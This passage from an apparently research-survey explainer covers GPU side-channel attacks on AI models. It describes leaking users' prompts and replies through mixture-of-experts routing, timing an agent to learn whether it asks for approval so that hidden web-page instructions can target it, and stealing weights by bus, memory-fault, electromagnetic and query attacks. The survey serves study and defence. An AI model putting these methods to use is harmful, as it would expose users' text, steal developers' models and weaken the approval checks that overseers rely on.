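They then trained a classifier on 8,000 artificial health prompts and tested it on 2,000 more. It had to name the illness from a list of 116, where guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. The table gives its accuracy on short prompts, using loads that the researchers recorded directly in the software:

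| Model | Experts per layer | Free text | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 Lite | 64 | 56.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 74.4% | 100% |
| TinyMixtral | 4 | 9.5% | 47.3% |

Accuracy on DeepSeek's templates was 99.8% when the attacker used thread counts from the GPU instead of the direct record. The free-text results are more relevant to ordinary conversations, because only a few words change in a template, so nearly all the variation in the loads comes from the facts the attacker wants. TinyMixtral leaked much less because its four experts are less specialised.

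### Recovering the reply

To reconstruct the model's reply, the spy needs to know which experts ran for each output token. Ding and colleagues got this from the translation lookaside buffer, a cache of recent address translations whose highest level all the SMs share. The spy first reads 4 GB of its own data to push out every stored translation. After the victim produces one token, the spy times a read from each region of the memory that holds the experts. A fast read means the victim has recently used that region.

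The spy recovers which experts ran but not their order, although Ding and colleagues call the result an "expert sequence". Each stored translation covers 32 MB, and neighbouring experts share some of these regions, so the spy sometimes reports an expert that didn't run. In one example, it reported expert 61 along with the active experts 60, 62 and 63. It correctly identified 94.3% of the active experts.

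The model chooses six of 64 experts in every layer, with about 75 million possible choices each time, so the combination can identify a token quite precisely. The researchers recovered 82.5% of the tokens in DeepSeek's replies from the GPU signal, and 93.6% from exact records of the chosen experts. Some of the mistakes were close in meaning to the original, such as "home mouse" for "house mouse".

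The attack targets other people's prompts and the model's answers, and the spy learns almost nothing new about the architecture. The attacker has to know the model to train the classifiers, and Ding and colleagues assume that the spy and the victim share the model's library in memory. A spy that can time reads from the victim's experts already has access to their weights.

The thread-count attack also needs unusual access. Ding and colleagues state that Nsight works without root privileges, but their spy reads the thread counts of another program's kernels, which another user with an ordinary account normally cannot do.

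Other users make the address-translation signal less reliable. When one other copy of the model ran at the same time, the spy identified experts with 85.1% accuracy, down from 94.3%, and with three copies accuracy fell to 68.3%. Ding and colleagues tested models on single GPUs and left models spread across several GPUs to future work.

A model without experts does similar work for any text of a given length, but the length can also leak information. Song and colleagues used the duration of a reply to guess whether the model had refused a request, since refusals are often short. On a small Qwen model, they reached a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, which is the average of the accuracy for refusals and for answers. The method failed on Mistral-7B, which rarely refused and gave full-length answers to prompts it was supposed to reject.

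### An agent's approval setting

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending messages or deleting files. Its operator may instruct it to ask for approval before any action with serious consequences, or to go ahead without asking. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a spy on the same GPU could tell which instruction an agent had. Knowing this would help someone who plans to hide malicious instructions in a web page, because an agent that doesn't ask for approval is an easier target.

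The victim was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, running on an A100. The two instructions were the same length, and the text of the task was identical under both. The model had processed the instruction and stored the results before the spy began measuring, but each token of the task still draws on those results through attention. This changes the numbers that reach the router, which may then pick different experts. The software ran each chosen expert separately, so using more experts took more time. In one experiment, requests under the "ask first" instruction finished 83 milliseconds sooner on average.

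The spy timed interruptions to its own short loop, as in TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, so it needed neither counters nor telemetry. The attacker had already run each task under both settings on the same GPU to get reference timings. For each unknown agent, the spy combined its timings from two requests and chose the setting with the closer reference.

Fu and colleagues fixed their method in advance and hid the correct answers until they had committed to their predictions. The main test covered 120 scenarios in which nobody had approved the action, and the spy's balanced accuracy was 94.17%, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all five kinds of authorisation, the spy was right in 1,093 of 1,200 cases. It was still right 88.82% of the time on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both settings, so it did not need a visible difference in behaviour.

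The attacker needed a lot of information to achieve this. They had to know both possible instructions, the model, the exact task and the order of the requests. The requests ran one at a time, and no third program used that part of the GPU. The measurements also slowed the victim considerably, as a comparison of different pauses between the spy's kernels shows:

| Spy's activity | Balanced accuracy | Victim's median time per request |
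|---|---|---|
| No spy | – | 2.5 seconds |
| No pause | 95.83% | 11.8 seconds |
| 1-millisecond pause | 93.75% | 7.5 seconds |
| 5-millisecond pause | 62.50% | 3.8 seconds |

The main test used the 1-millisecond setting, at which requests took three times as long as usual. An operator who monitors response times would probably notice. With the longer pause, requests slowed less, but the spy did little better than chance.

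The experiments also tested MIG, which Kim and colleagues had expected to stop this kind of timing. A spy in a neighbouring MIG instance detected no activity from the victim, but information did leak between instances through power readings. In a separate experiment, a program in one instance deliberately encoded a summary of expert choices as half-second bursts of arithmetic. An observer in the other instance decoded all 25,920 bits correctly from the power readings of the whole board. This supports *Energon*'s assumption that MIG doesn't hide power use. However, the experiment used a covert channel with a cooperating sender, so it doesn't show that an observer could recognise an ordinary model.

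An operator can avoid the timing leak by keeping the approval rule out of the model's prompt. Fu and colleagues tested a version in which the agent always proposes an action and a separate trusted program decides whether it needs approval, so the model receives the same text under both settings. The spy's accuracy fell from 95.83% to 37.50%, with unanswered cases counted as errors. The test gave the trusted program each action's type and authorisation status, which a real agent's software would have to work out itself.

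### How batching changes the leak

*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) describes how a serving engine such as vLLM advances all the requests in a batch one step at a time, with the GPU reading the model's weights once per step for the whole batch. Under continuous batching, requests can join or leave the batch between steps.

Batching requests mixes different users' expert choices. Suppose each request uses six of a layer's 64 experts, chosen at random. Eight requests would then activate about 35 experts in each step, and 32 requests would activate about 61. A spy who sees nearly every expert active can't tell which request used which. Real choices aren't random, so the numbers would differ. The load on each expert could still reveal something about the batch as a whole.

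Kernel fusion removes another part of the signal. *MoEcho* and *PolicySniff* both rely on software that runs each expert separately, while faster software combines the experts into a fixed series of kernels. When Fu and colleagues profiled vLLM with fused kernels, all 360 decoding steps they recorded launched the same pattern of 216 kernels. However, this profile did not cover prefill, which *PolicySniff* and *MoEcho*'s prompt attack both measure. The running time of fused kernels may also depend on the routing.

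The production system that withstood Song and colleagues' attack combined vLLM with LMCache, which stores the results of earlier processing for reuse. It leaked nothing measurable even with a batch of 48 requests. On simpler systems that did leak, the spy needed gaps of at least a couple of seconds between requests. When two requests overlapped throughout a test, it counted only two replies out of 60. The length estimate by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, which was off by 4.6 tokens on average, also assumes that the model handles one request at a time.

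Batching affects power readings in a similar way. *AGFT* (2025) measures power on an A800 running Llama 2 7B. When all the requests started together, prefill and decoding showed up as separate power levels. Under continuous batching, the two phases overlapped and power fluctuated at a high level throughout. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) finds that power under continuous batching depends largely on how many requests are active and whether the GPU is processing new prompts.

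Power is also a weaker indicator of load once a GPU is busy. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a Blackwell GPU drew 662 watts at one request per second, 792 at four and 802 at sixteen. Between four and sixteen requests per second, power rose by just over 1% while the number of tokens processed rose by 29%.

How an operator sets up a model can matter as much as which model it is. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B drew an average of 551 watts per GPU on one H100, 527 on two and 439 on four. An attacker who had recorded the model only on a single GPU might not recognise it on four.

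Power use still depends on the model when requests are batched. *WattGPU* (2026) predicts average power from published details of the model and the GPU. On types of GPU not in its training data, its median error was at most 3.4% for offline runs and 13.5% for servers. This accuracy suggests that an observer could use average power to rule out some candidate models, more easily when the load is steady.

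Batching would hide less from an observer with a full kernel trace, because a larger batch changes only M in the first section's example. It therefore protects individual users' text better than it protects the architecture from an administrator with a profiler.

### Recognising jobs across a data centre

Operators also have reasons to identify what runs on their machines, such as finding jobs that waste resources. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides labelled recordings of 3,430 jobs from a cluster of V100 GPUs. The jobs trained 26 kinds of neural network, including image models and the language models BERT and DistilBERT. The recordings contain seven readings for each GPU: power, two temperatures, two measures of utilisation, memory used and memory free.

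Tang and colleagues cut a 60-second window from each recording and calculated how strongly each pair of readings varied together. Using these 28 numbers, a random forest identified the network with 93.02% accuracy when the window came from the middle of the job and 81.80% when it came from the start, perhaps because many programs load and prepare data in similar ways. One job can use several GPUs, and the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings. Recordings of the same job may therefore have appeared in both the training and the test data, which would have made the task easier.

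Work from 2026 focuses on distinguishing training from other GPU uses, because proposed AI rules would require checks on who is training large models. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) records nine readings per GPU once per second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and PCIe traffic. The dataset contains 1,404 recordings from nine types of GPU, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. A random forest distinguished training from all other jobs with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs as training.

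Training stands out partly because it includes a backward phase, which needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward phase. Classifiers trained on one type of data-centre GPU were consistently more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on consumer cards often fell below 50% accuracy on data-centre GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari compare their approach with WAVE, which uses 24 performance counters to sort running models into families with 87% to 93% accuracy. Reading those counters through Nsight Compute adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, while reading the basic telemetry adds no measurable time, so an operator would prefer telemetry for continuous monitoring. The two systems' scores aren't comparable because the systems perform different tasks.

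An outside inspector might not trust readings that pass through the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and took 10 million readings per second. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in the classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power while the GPU updated the weights. This drop is common to many models, so it does not help to identify a particular one.

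Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single GPU, but a meter on a whole building would record the combined power draw of thousands of jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies that problem with simulated power data, for lack of real recordings.

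## What an architecture leak is worth, and why it stops short of the weights

The attacks described above recovered from as little as the size of one layer to a nearly complete list of layers. Only Hermes, which read the data crossing the PCIe bus, also recovered a network's weights. Without the weights, an attacker can still use the architecture to design images that fool the network, or to prepare to steal the weights by other means. The leak is worth little if the attacker already knows which published design the company uses.

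### The attacks side by side

The table lists the main attacks roughly in order of how much of the architecture they recovered. The last row concerns users' text instead.

| Attack | Observer | Rights needed | Signal | Victim | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2018) | Program running alongside the victim | Access to its own counters | Its own counters | One known small network | Size of the input layer |
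| Dutta and colleagues | Program on another GPU in the same server | Permission to use memory on the victim's GPU | Cache timing over NVLink | One known small network | Signs of the hidden layer's size |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Any user of the machine | Ordinary account | Power and temperature | Transformers | Family, and the number of heads or layers from a short list |
| Zhang and colleagues | Program using the same NVLink connection | Ordinary account for timings, counter access for traffic | Link timings and traffic | 18 applications, ten of them neural networks | Name |
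| Kim and colleagues | Program taking turns with the victim | Ordinary account | Length of the victim's turns | 20 image classifiers in training | Name |
| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, EZClone | Person who runs the victim program | Permission to profile it | Summary profile | 36 image classifiers | Name |
| Wei and colleagues | Program taking turns with the victim | Access to its own counters | Its own counters after each wait | Three networks in training | Layer sequence and dimensions |
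| Hu and colleagues | Owner of the device | Physical access, simulated with counters | Run times and memory traffic | Image classifiers | Layer sequence and approximate dimensions |
| O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, PyTorch trace | Person who runs the victim program | Permission to replace its PyTorch files | PyTorch's own record of operations | PyTorch's vision models | Whole architecture |
| Ding and colleagues | Program sharing the victim's GPU | Profiler access or shared memory | Use of each expert | Mixture-of-experts language models | Users' prompts and the replies |

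Attackers with only an ordinary user account learned at most a model's name or a few settings from a list of candidates. Every attack that reconstructed a whole sequence of layers needed performance counters, physical access or control of the victim's software.

A more detailed leak is not always more useful to an attacker. The size of one layer in a known program is worth almost nothing. Knowing the architecture family narrows the search for a similar network, and a layer sequence with approximate dimensions lets the attacker build and train a network that resembles the victim. But if the company used a published design, the design's name is more useful than that sequence, because the attacker can look up the exact dimensions.

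Anwar and colleagues add that many companies now fine-tune a public model, training it a little more on their own data, instead of training a network from scratch. Learning the model's name can therefore lead an attacker to downloadable weights close to the victim's. In that case the name is worth more than a reconstruction of the architecture, but the reverse is true for a design the company developed itself.

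Leaks of prompts and replies harm a model's users but reveal almost nothing to its competitors, so they should be measured separately from architecture leaks.

### Why counts do not contain the weights

In the first section's example, replacing every weight in a matrix with a random number left all the counts unchanged. The same is true of dense arithmetic in a whole model. Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose design is public, has 80 identical blocks, 64 attention heads in each block and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. It represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, which the fully connected part of each block expands to 28,672. These figures, a few more settings and the order of operations in one block fit in a few hundred bytes. At 16 bits per weight, the model's 70 billion weights take up about 140 GB, which is several hundred million times as much.

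This difference in size would not stop a patient attacker. The weights total 1.12 trillion bits, and a counter reading holds at most 64, so the attacker would need at least 17.5 billion readings. If the model ran 1,000 kernels per token and the attacker read ten counters for each kernel, collecting them would take 1.75 million tokens, which a busy service soon produces.

The counts for one token repeat those for the previous token, apart from noise and the slow growth of the attention step as the text gets longer. A million recordings would therefore reveal the shapes of the matrices more reliably but add nothing about their weights.

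Some encryption programs use part of the secret key to decide which entry of a table to read, so an attacker who learns which part of the cache the program used also learns something about the key. A fully connected layer, by contrast, reads all of its weights in an order that doesn't depend on their values. *DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) gives this independence as the reason that side channels had revealed architectures but not detailed weights.

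### Hardware and software that skip zeros

Counts do depend on the weights' values if a system skips zeros to save work. Suppose half the weights in the first section's matrix are zero, and a program stores and multiplies only the others. The program performs about 22.5 million multiplications per token instead of 45.1 million. An observer who knows the matrix's dimensions can tell from the count that half the weights are zero, but not which ones, and learns nothing about the values of the rest.

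Ordinary PyTorch multiplies by the zeros too, so it doesn't leak even this much. NVIDIA's tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step, can skip zeros only in a fixed pattern of two in every four weights, so the saving is the same for every matrix in that format.

Skipping zeros in a layer's results can reveal more than the architecture. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that recovered both the architecture and the parameters from the memory access patterns of an accelerator, a chip built specifically for neural networks. In an idealised example, a neuron multiplies its input x by a weight w, adds a bias b (another learned number) and applies a ReLU, so its output is zero unless w × x + b is positive. If w is 0.3, b is −0.6 and the chip writes only nonzero outputs to memory, an attacker who slowly raises x sees an extra write as soon as x passes 2 and can infer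 that b is −2 times w.

This gives only the ratio of the two numbers, and the attacker has to choose the inputs and detect a single write. A GPU running an ordinary ReLU kernel writes the zeros as well, so the number of writes stays the same.

The time a network saves by skipping multiplications by zero can also expose its input. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a timing attack on such networks in which the attacker predicted the network's output from its running time.

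### Stealing weights from the bus

Attackers who obtained weights used signals that carry the values themselves. In *Hermes Attack*, the attacker placed a commercial bus analyser on the PCIe bus between the CPU and the GPU and recorded the unencrypted packets.

The attacker did not need to know the victim's architecture, because the traffic contained the kernels' code and settings as well as the weights. They first had to run known models to build a database that matched kernels to layer types. They then had to sort packets that arrived out of order and discard the 98% or more that were irrelevant. The attack recorded three image classifiers as each processed a single image, then rebuilt each one in 5 to 17 minutes. On 10,000 test images, the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals.

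Rakin and colleagues call this "essentially an overt channel", since the weights cross the bus in readable form and encryption would stop the attack. Confidential computing provides that encryption, but according to Jain and colleagues, it adds roughly 10–20% to response times, and most models run without it. They also point out that a language model's server loads the weights once, when it starts, and then keeps them in GPU memory. An attacker would have to be recording bus traffic at that moment or find a way to make the server restart.

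### Stealing weights through memory faults

Rakin and colleagues attacked a network running on a CPU, so we can infer little about GPU memory from their method. It uses Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory chips. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the bits stored next to it, so the attacker gets their own data stored beside the victim's weights, checks which of their own bits have flipped, and infers the victim's bits.

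The attacker had to know how the layers were connected and how large they were. In about 17 days, the attack recovered the leading bit of around 90% of the 11 million eight-bit weights in a ResNet-18, and all eight bits of more than half of them. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the attack would take about 300 years on a model with 70 billion weights.

Even without the missing bits, Rakin and colleagues trained a copy of the network that came within about four percentage points of the original's accuracy. They used the leaked bits to restrict the range of each weight.

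### Stealing weights from electromagnetic emissions

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) read weights from two small NVIDIA GPUs made for edge devices, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They held a probe close to the chip and recorded its electromagnetic emissions. Researchers had already read weights this way from simpler chips, such as microcontrollers, but not from GPUs.

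Unlike the counts, the emissions depend on the values being processed, because they vary slightly with how many bits change. Two bits flip when a register goes from 0 to 3, and seven flip when it goes from 0 to 127. The attacker gives the network many known inputs, guesses a weight, and calculates how many bits would flip for each input if the guess were right. The guess whose predictions best match the recorded emissions is probably correct.

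To extract the weights from a chip's physical emissions, an attacker needs the architecture, because they must know which calculation the chip is performing at each moment. They also need an identical device to find out where and when the weights leak. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) describes recovering the architecture from emissions and timing too, so one physical observer could in principle carry out both stages.

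Horvath and colleagues extracted 9,564 parameters from two layers of an image classifier on the Jetson Nano and 316 from one layer on the Orin Nano. Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano, and some parameters needed up to 20 million recordings. Calculating each weight then took about six minutes, so a million would take one computer more than 11 years, although many computers could share the work. The researchers considered extracting a whole model beyond their own resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

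In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extended the method to tensor cores, which perform most of the arithmetic in language models. They modelled the emissions of all 32 threads in a warp together instead of one thread at a time. On an Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network whose architecture they knew, using an average of 100,000 to 300,000 recordings per weight. *BarraCUDA* also averaged about 300,000 for 8-bit weights, so the improvement is smaller than *Kraken* suggests by saying that *BarraCUDA* needed "millions".

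*Kraken* also reports a test with an antenna placed one metre from an RTX 4090, behind glass, while the GPU ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B. The test assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and wanted the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. The emissions therefore carry information about weights at that distance, but the paper says that exploiting it is not yet practical.

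They also argue that a thief may not need to steal every weight. Many developers adapt an open model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices for each matrix it adapts. For the 4,096 × 11,008 matrix in the first section, LoRA matrices 16 numbers wide would add 16 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 241,664 weights, about 0.5% of the original 45 million. An attacker who identifies the open model from a leak can download its original weights and would only have to steal the LoRA weights.

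### Does the architecture help an attacker?

Hu and colleagues tested whether DeepSniffer's reconstructions were useful for making adversarial images, which have changes that people can hardly notice but that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The attacks were targeted, so an attempt succeeded only if the victim model gave the wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

The victim was a ResNet18 whose weights the attacker couldn't see. The attacker therefore used four substitute networks, altered each image until it fooled the substitutes, and then gave it to the victim. The test used 1,000 photographs from ten categories:

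| Substitute networks | Success against the victim |
|---|---|
| Mixture of four designs from unrelated families | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
| Four reconstructions by DeepSniffer | 75.9% |

Knowing the right family raised the success rate well above that of the unrelated networks. The reconstructions raised it much further, even though their dimensions were wrong.

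However, the ResNet substitutes were all deeper than the victim, with 34 to 152 layers. Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who had learned that the victim was a ResNet18 and used the published design. Such an attacker would probably have done at least as well as one with a flawed reconstruction. The experiment also had only one victim. It is good evidence that a closely matched substitute helps the attacker, but not that reconstructing a network layer by layer is better than identifying which published design it uses.

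*DeepSteal* gives a less favourable picture of architecture on its own. Its attacker knew the exact architecture of a ResNet-18 but had only 4,096 training images, about 8% of the full set, with which to train a copy:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy of the copy | Victim's accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 72.68% | 62.58% |
| Architecture and leaked bits | 89.15% | 1.89% |
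| Everything | 93.16% | 0% |

Most of the attacks that used only the architecture failed, even though any wrong answer counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than a specific wrong answer. With the leaked bits, the attack was almost as strong as one by someone who had the whole network.

The two experiments used different images and training methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The gap may exist because a network trained on few examples makes different mistakes from the victim, even with the same layers. If so, an architecture would be most useful to an attacker who can also train it well. Rakin and colleagues did not test substitutes with the wrong architecture, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point drop in the victim's accuracy came from knowing the right architecture.

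Both victims had published designs, so the only secret would have been which one the company had chosen. Neither experiment included a language model.

### Learning a model's width from its answers

Researchers have learned part of the architecture of commercial language models without access to their hardware. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found the width of several such models, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, by sending them queries.

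The attack exploits the model's last layer, which turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width, so the scores can't vary freely. In a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, one prompt might produce the scores (1, 0, 2, 1) and another (0, 1, 1, 3). The scores for any other prompt must then be a weighted sum of these two lists, such as (2, 1, 5, 5), which is twice the first plus the second. If a prompt produced scores that weren't such a sum, the width would have to be at least 3.

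The attacker therefore collects lists of scores until each new one is a linear combination of those already collected. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model, this happened at 2,048 lists, matching the model's true width. On GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the true width of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services did not return the full list of scores, but OpenAI's interface reported the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to work out the other scores.

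The researchers found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, for one or two dollars each. Finding the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200 and $800 in queries. OpenAI confirmed that all the results were exactly right. For less than $20, the researchers also used queries to recover the last layer's weights for both ada and babbage, except for an unknown transformation that mixes the columns of the matrix. Event counts could not have revealed these weights.

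By comparison, Chaudhuri and colleagues did not recover a model's width from power and temperature. An operator who locks the performance counters but offers such an interface leaves an easier method of attack available.

But Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the query attack beyond the last layer, so it doesn't reveal the number of blocks or how the attention heads are arranged.

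OpenAI and Google both responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several such defenses. A provider could refuse any request that both adjusts the scores and reads the probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. It could also add false dimensions to the last layer, which in a test made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768.

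### What developers of the largest models keep secret

Carlini and colleagues note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of the architecture, "including model size", and that Google withheld the same information about PaLM 2. The usual reasons are competition and safety, since knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack. OpenAI allowed the researchers to publish the widths of three deprecated models but asked them to withhold the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. It evidently considered even one dimension worth protecting while a model was in use.

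A competitor who learned the full architecture of a leading model could skip some design experiments and estimate what the model costs to run. For a standard transformer with 80 blocks and a width of 8,192, the formula in the previous section gives 12 × 8,192² × 80, or about 64 billion weights, and each token needs roughly two operations per weight. This estimate requires both the width and the number of blocks, so a leaked width would become more valuable if a side channel revealed the number of blocks.

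The competitor would still lack the training data, the training method and the trained weights. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that training models such as GPT-4 costs more than $100 million. Jain and colleagues point out that someone who steals the weights could run or fine-tune the model for very little, while someone with only the architecture would have to pay for the training again.

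None of the teams in the comparison table tested their attack on a model of this kind in commercial service. Model developers often rent GPUs in other companies' data centres, so the people who run those machines are best placed to do so. A technician who could profile the model there might learn most of its architecture from kernel names and launch sizes. But if the same permissions also let the technician copy the weights file, the profile would add almost nothing.
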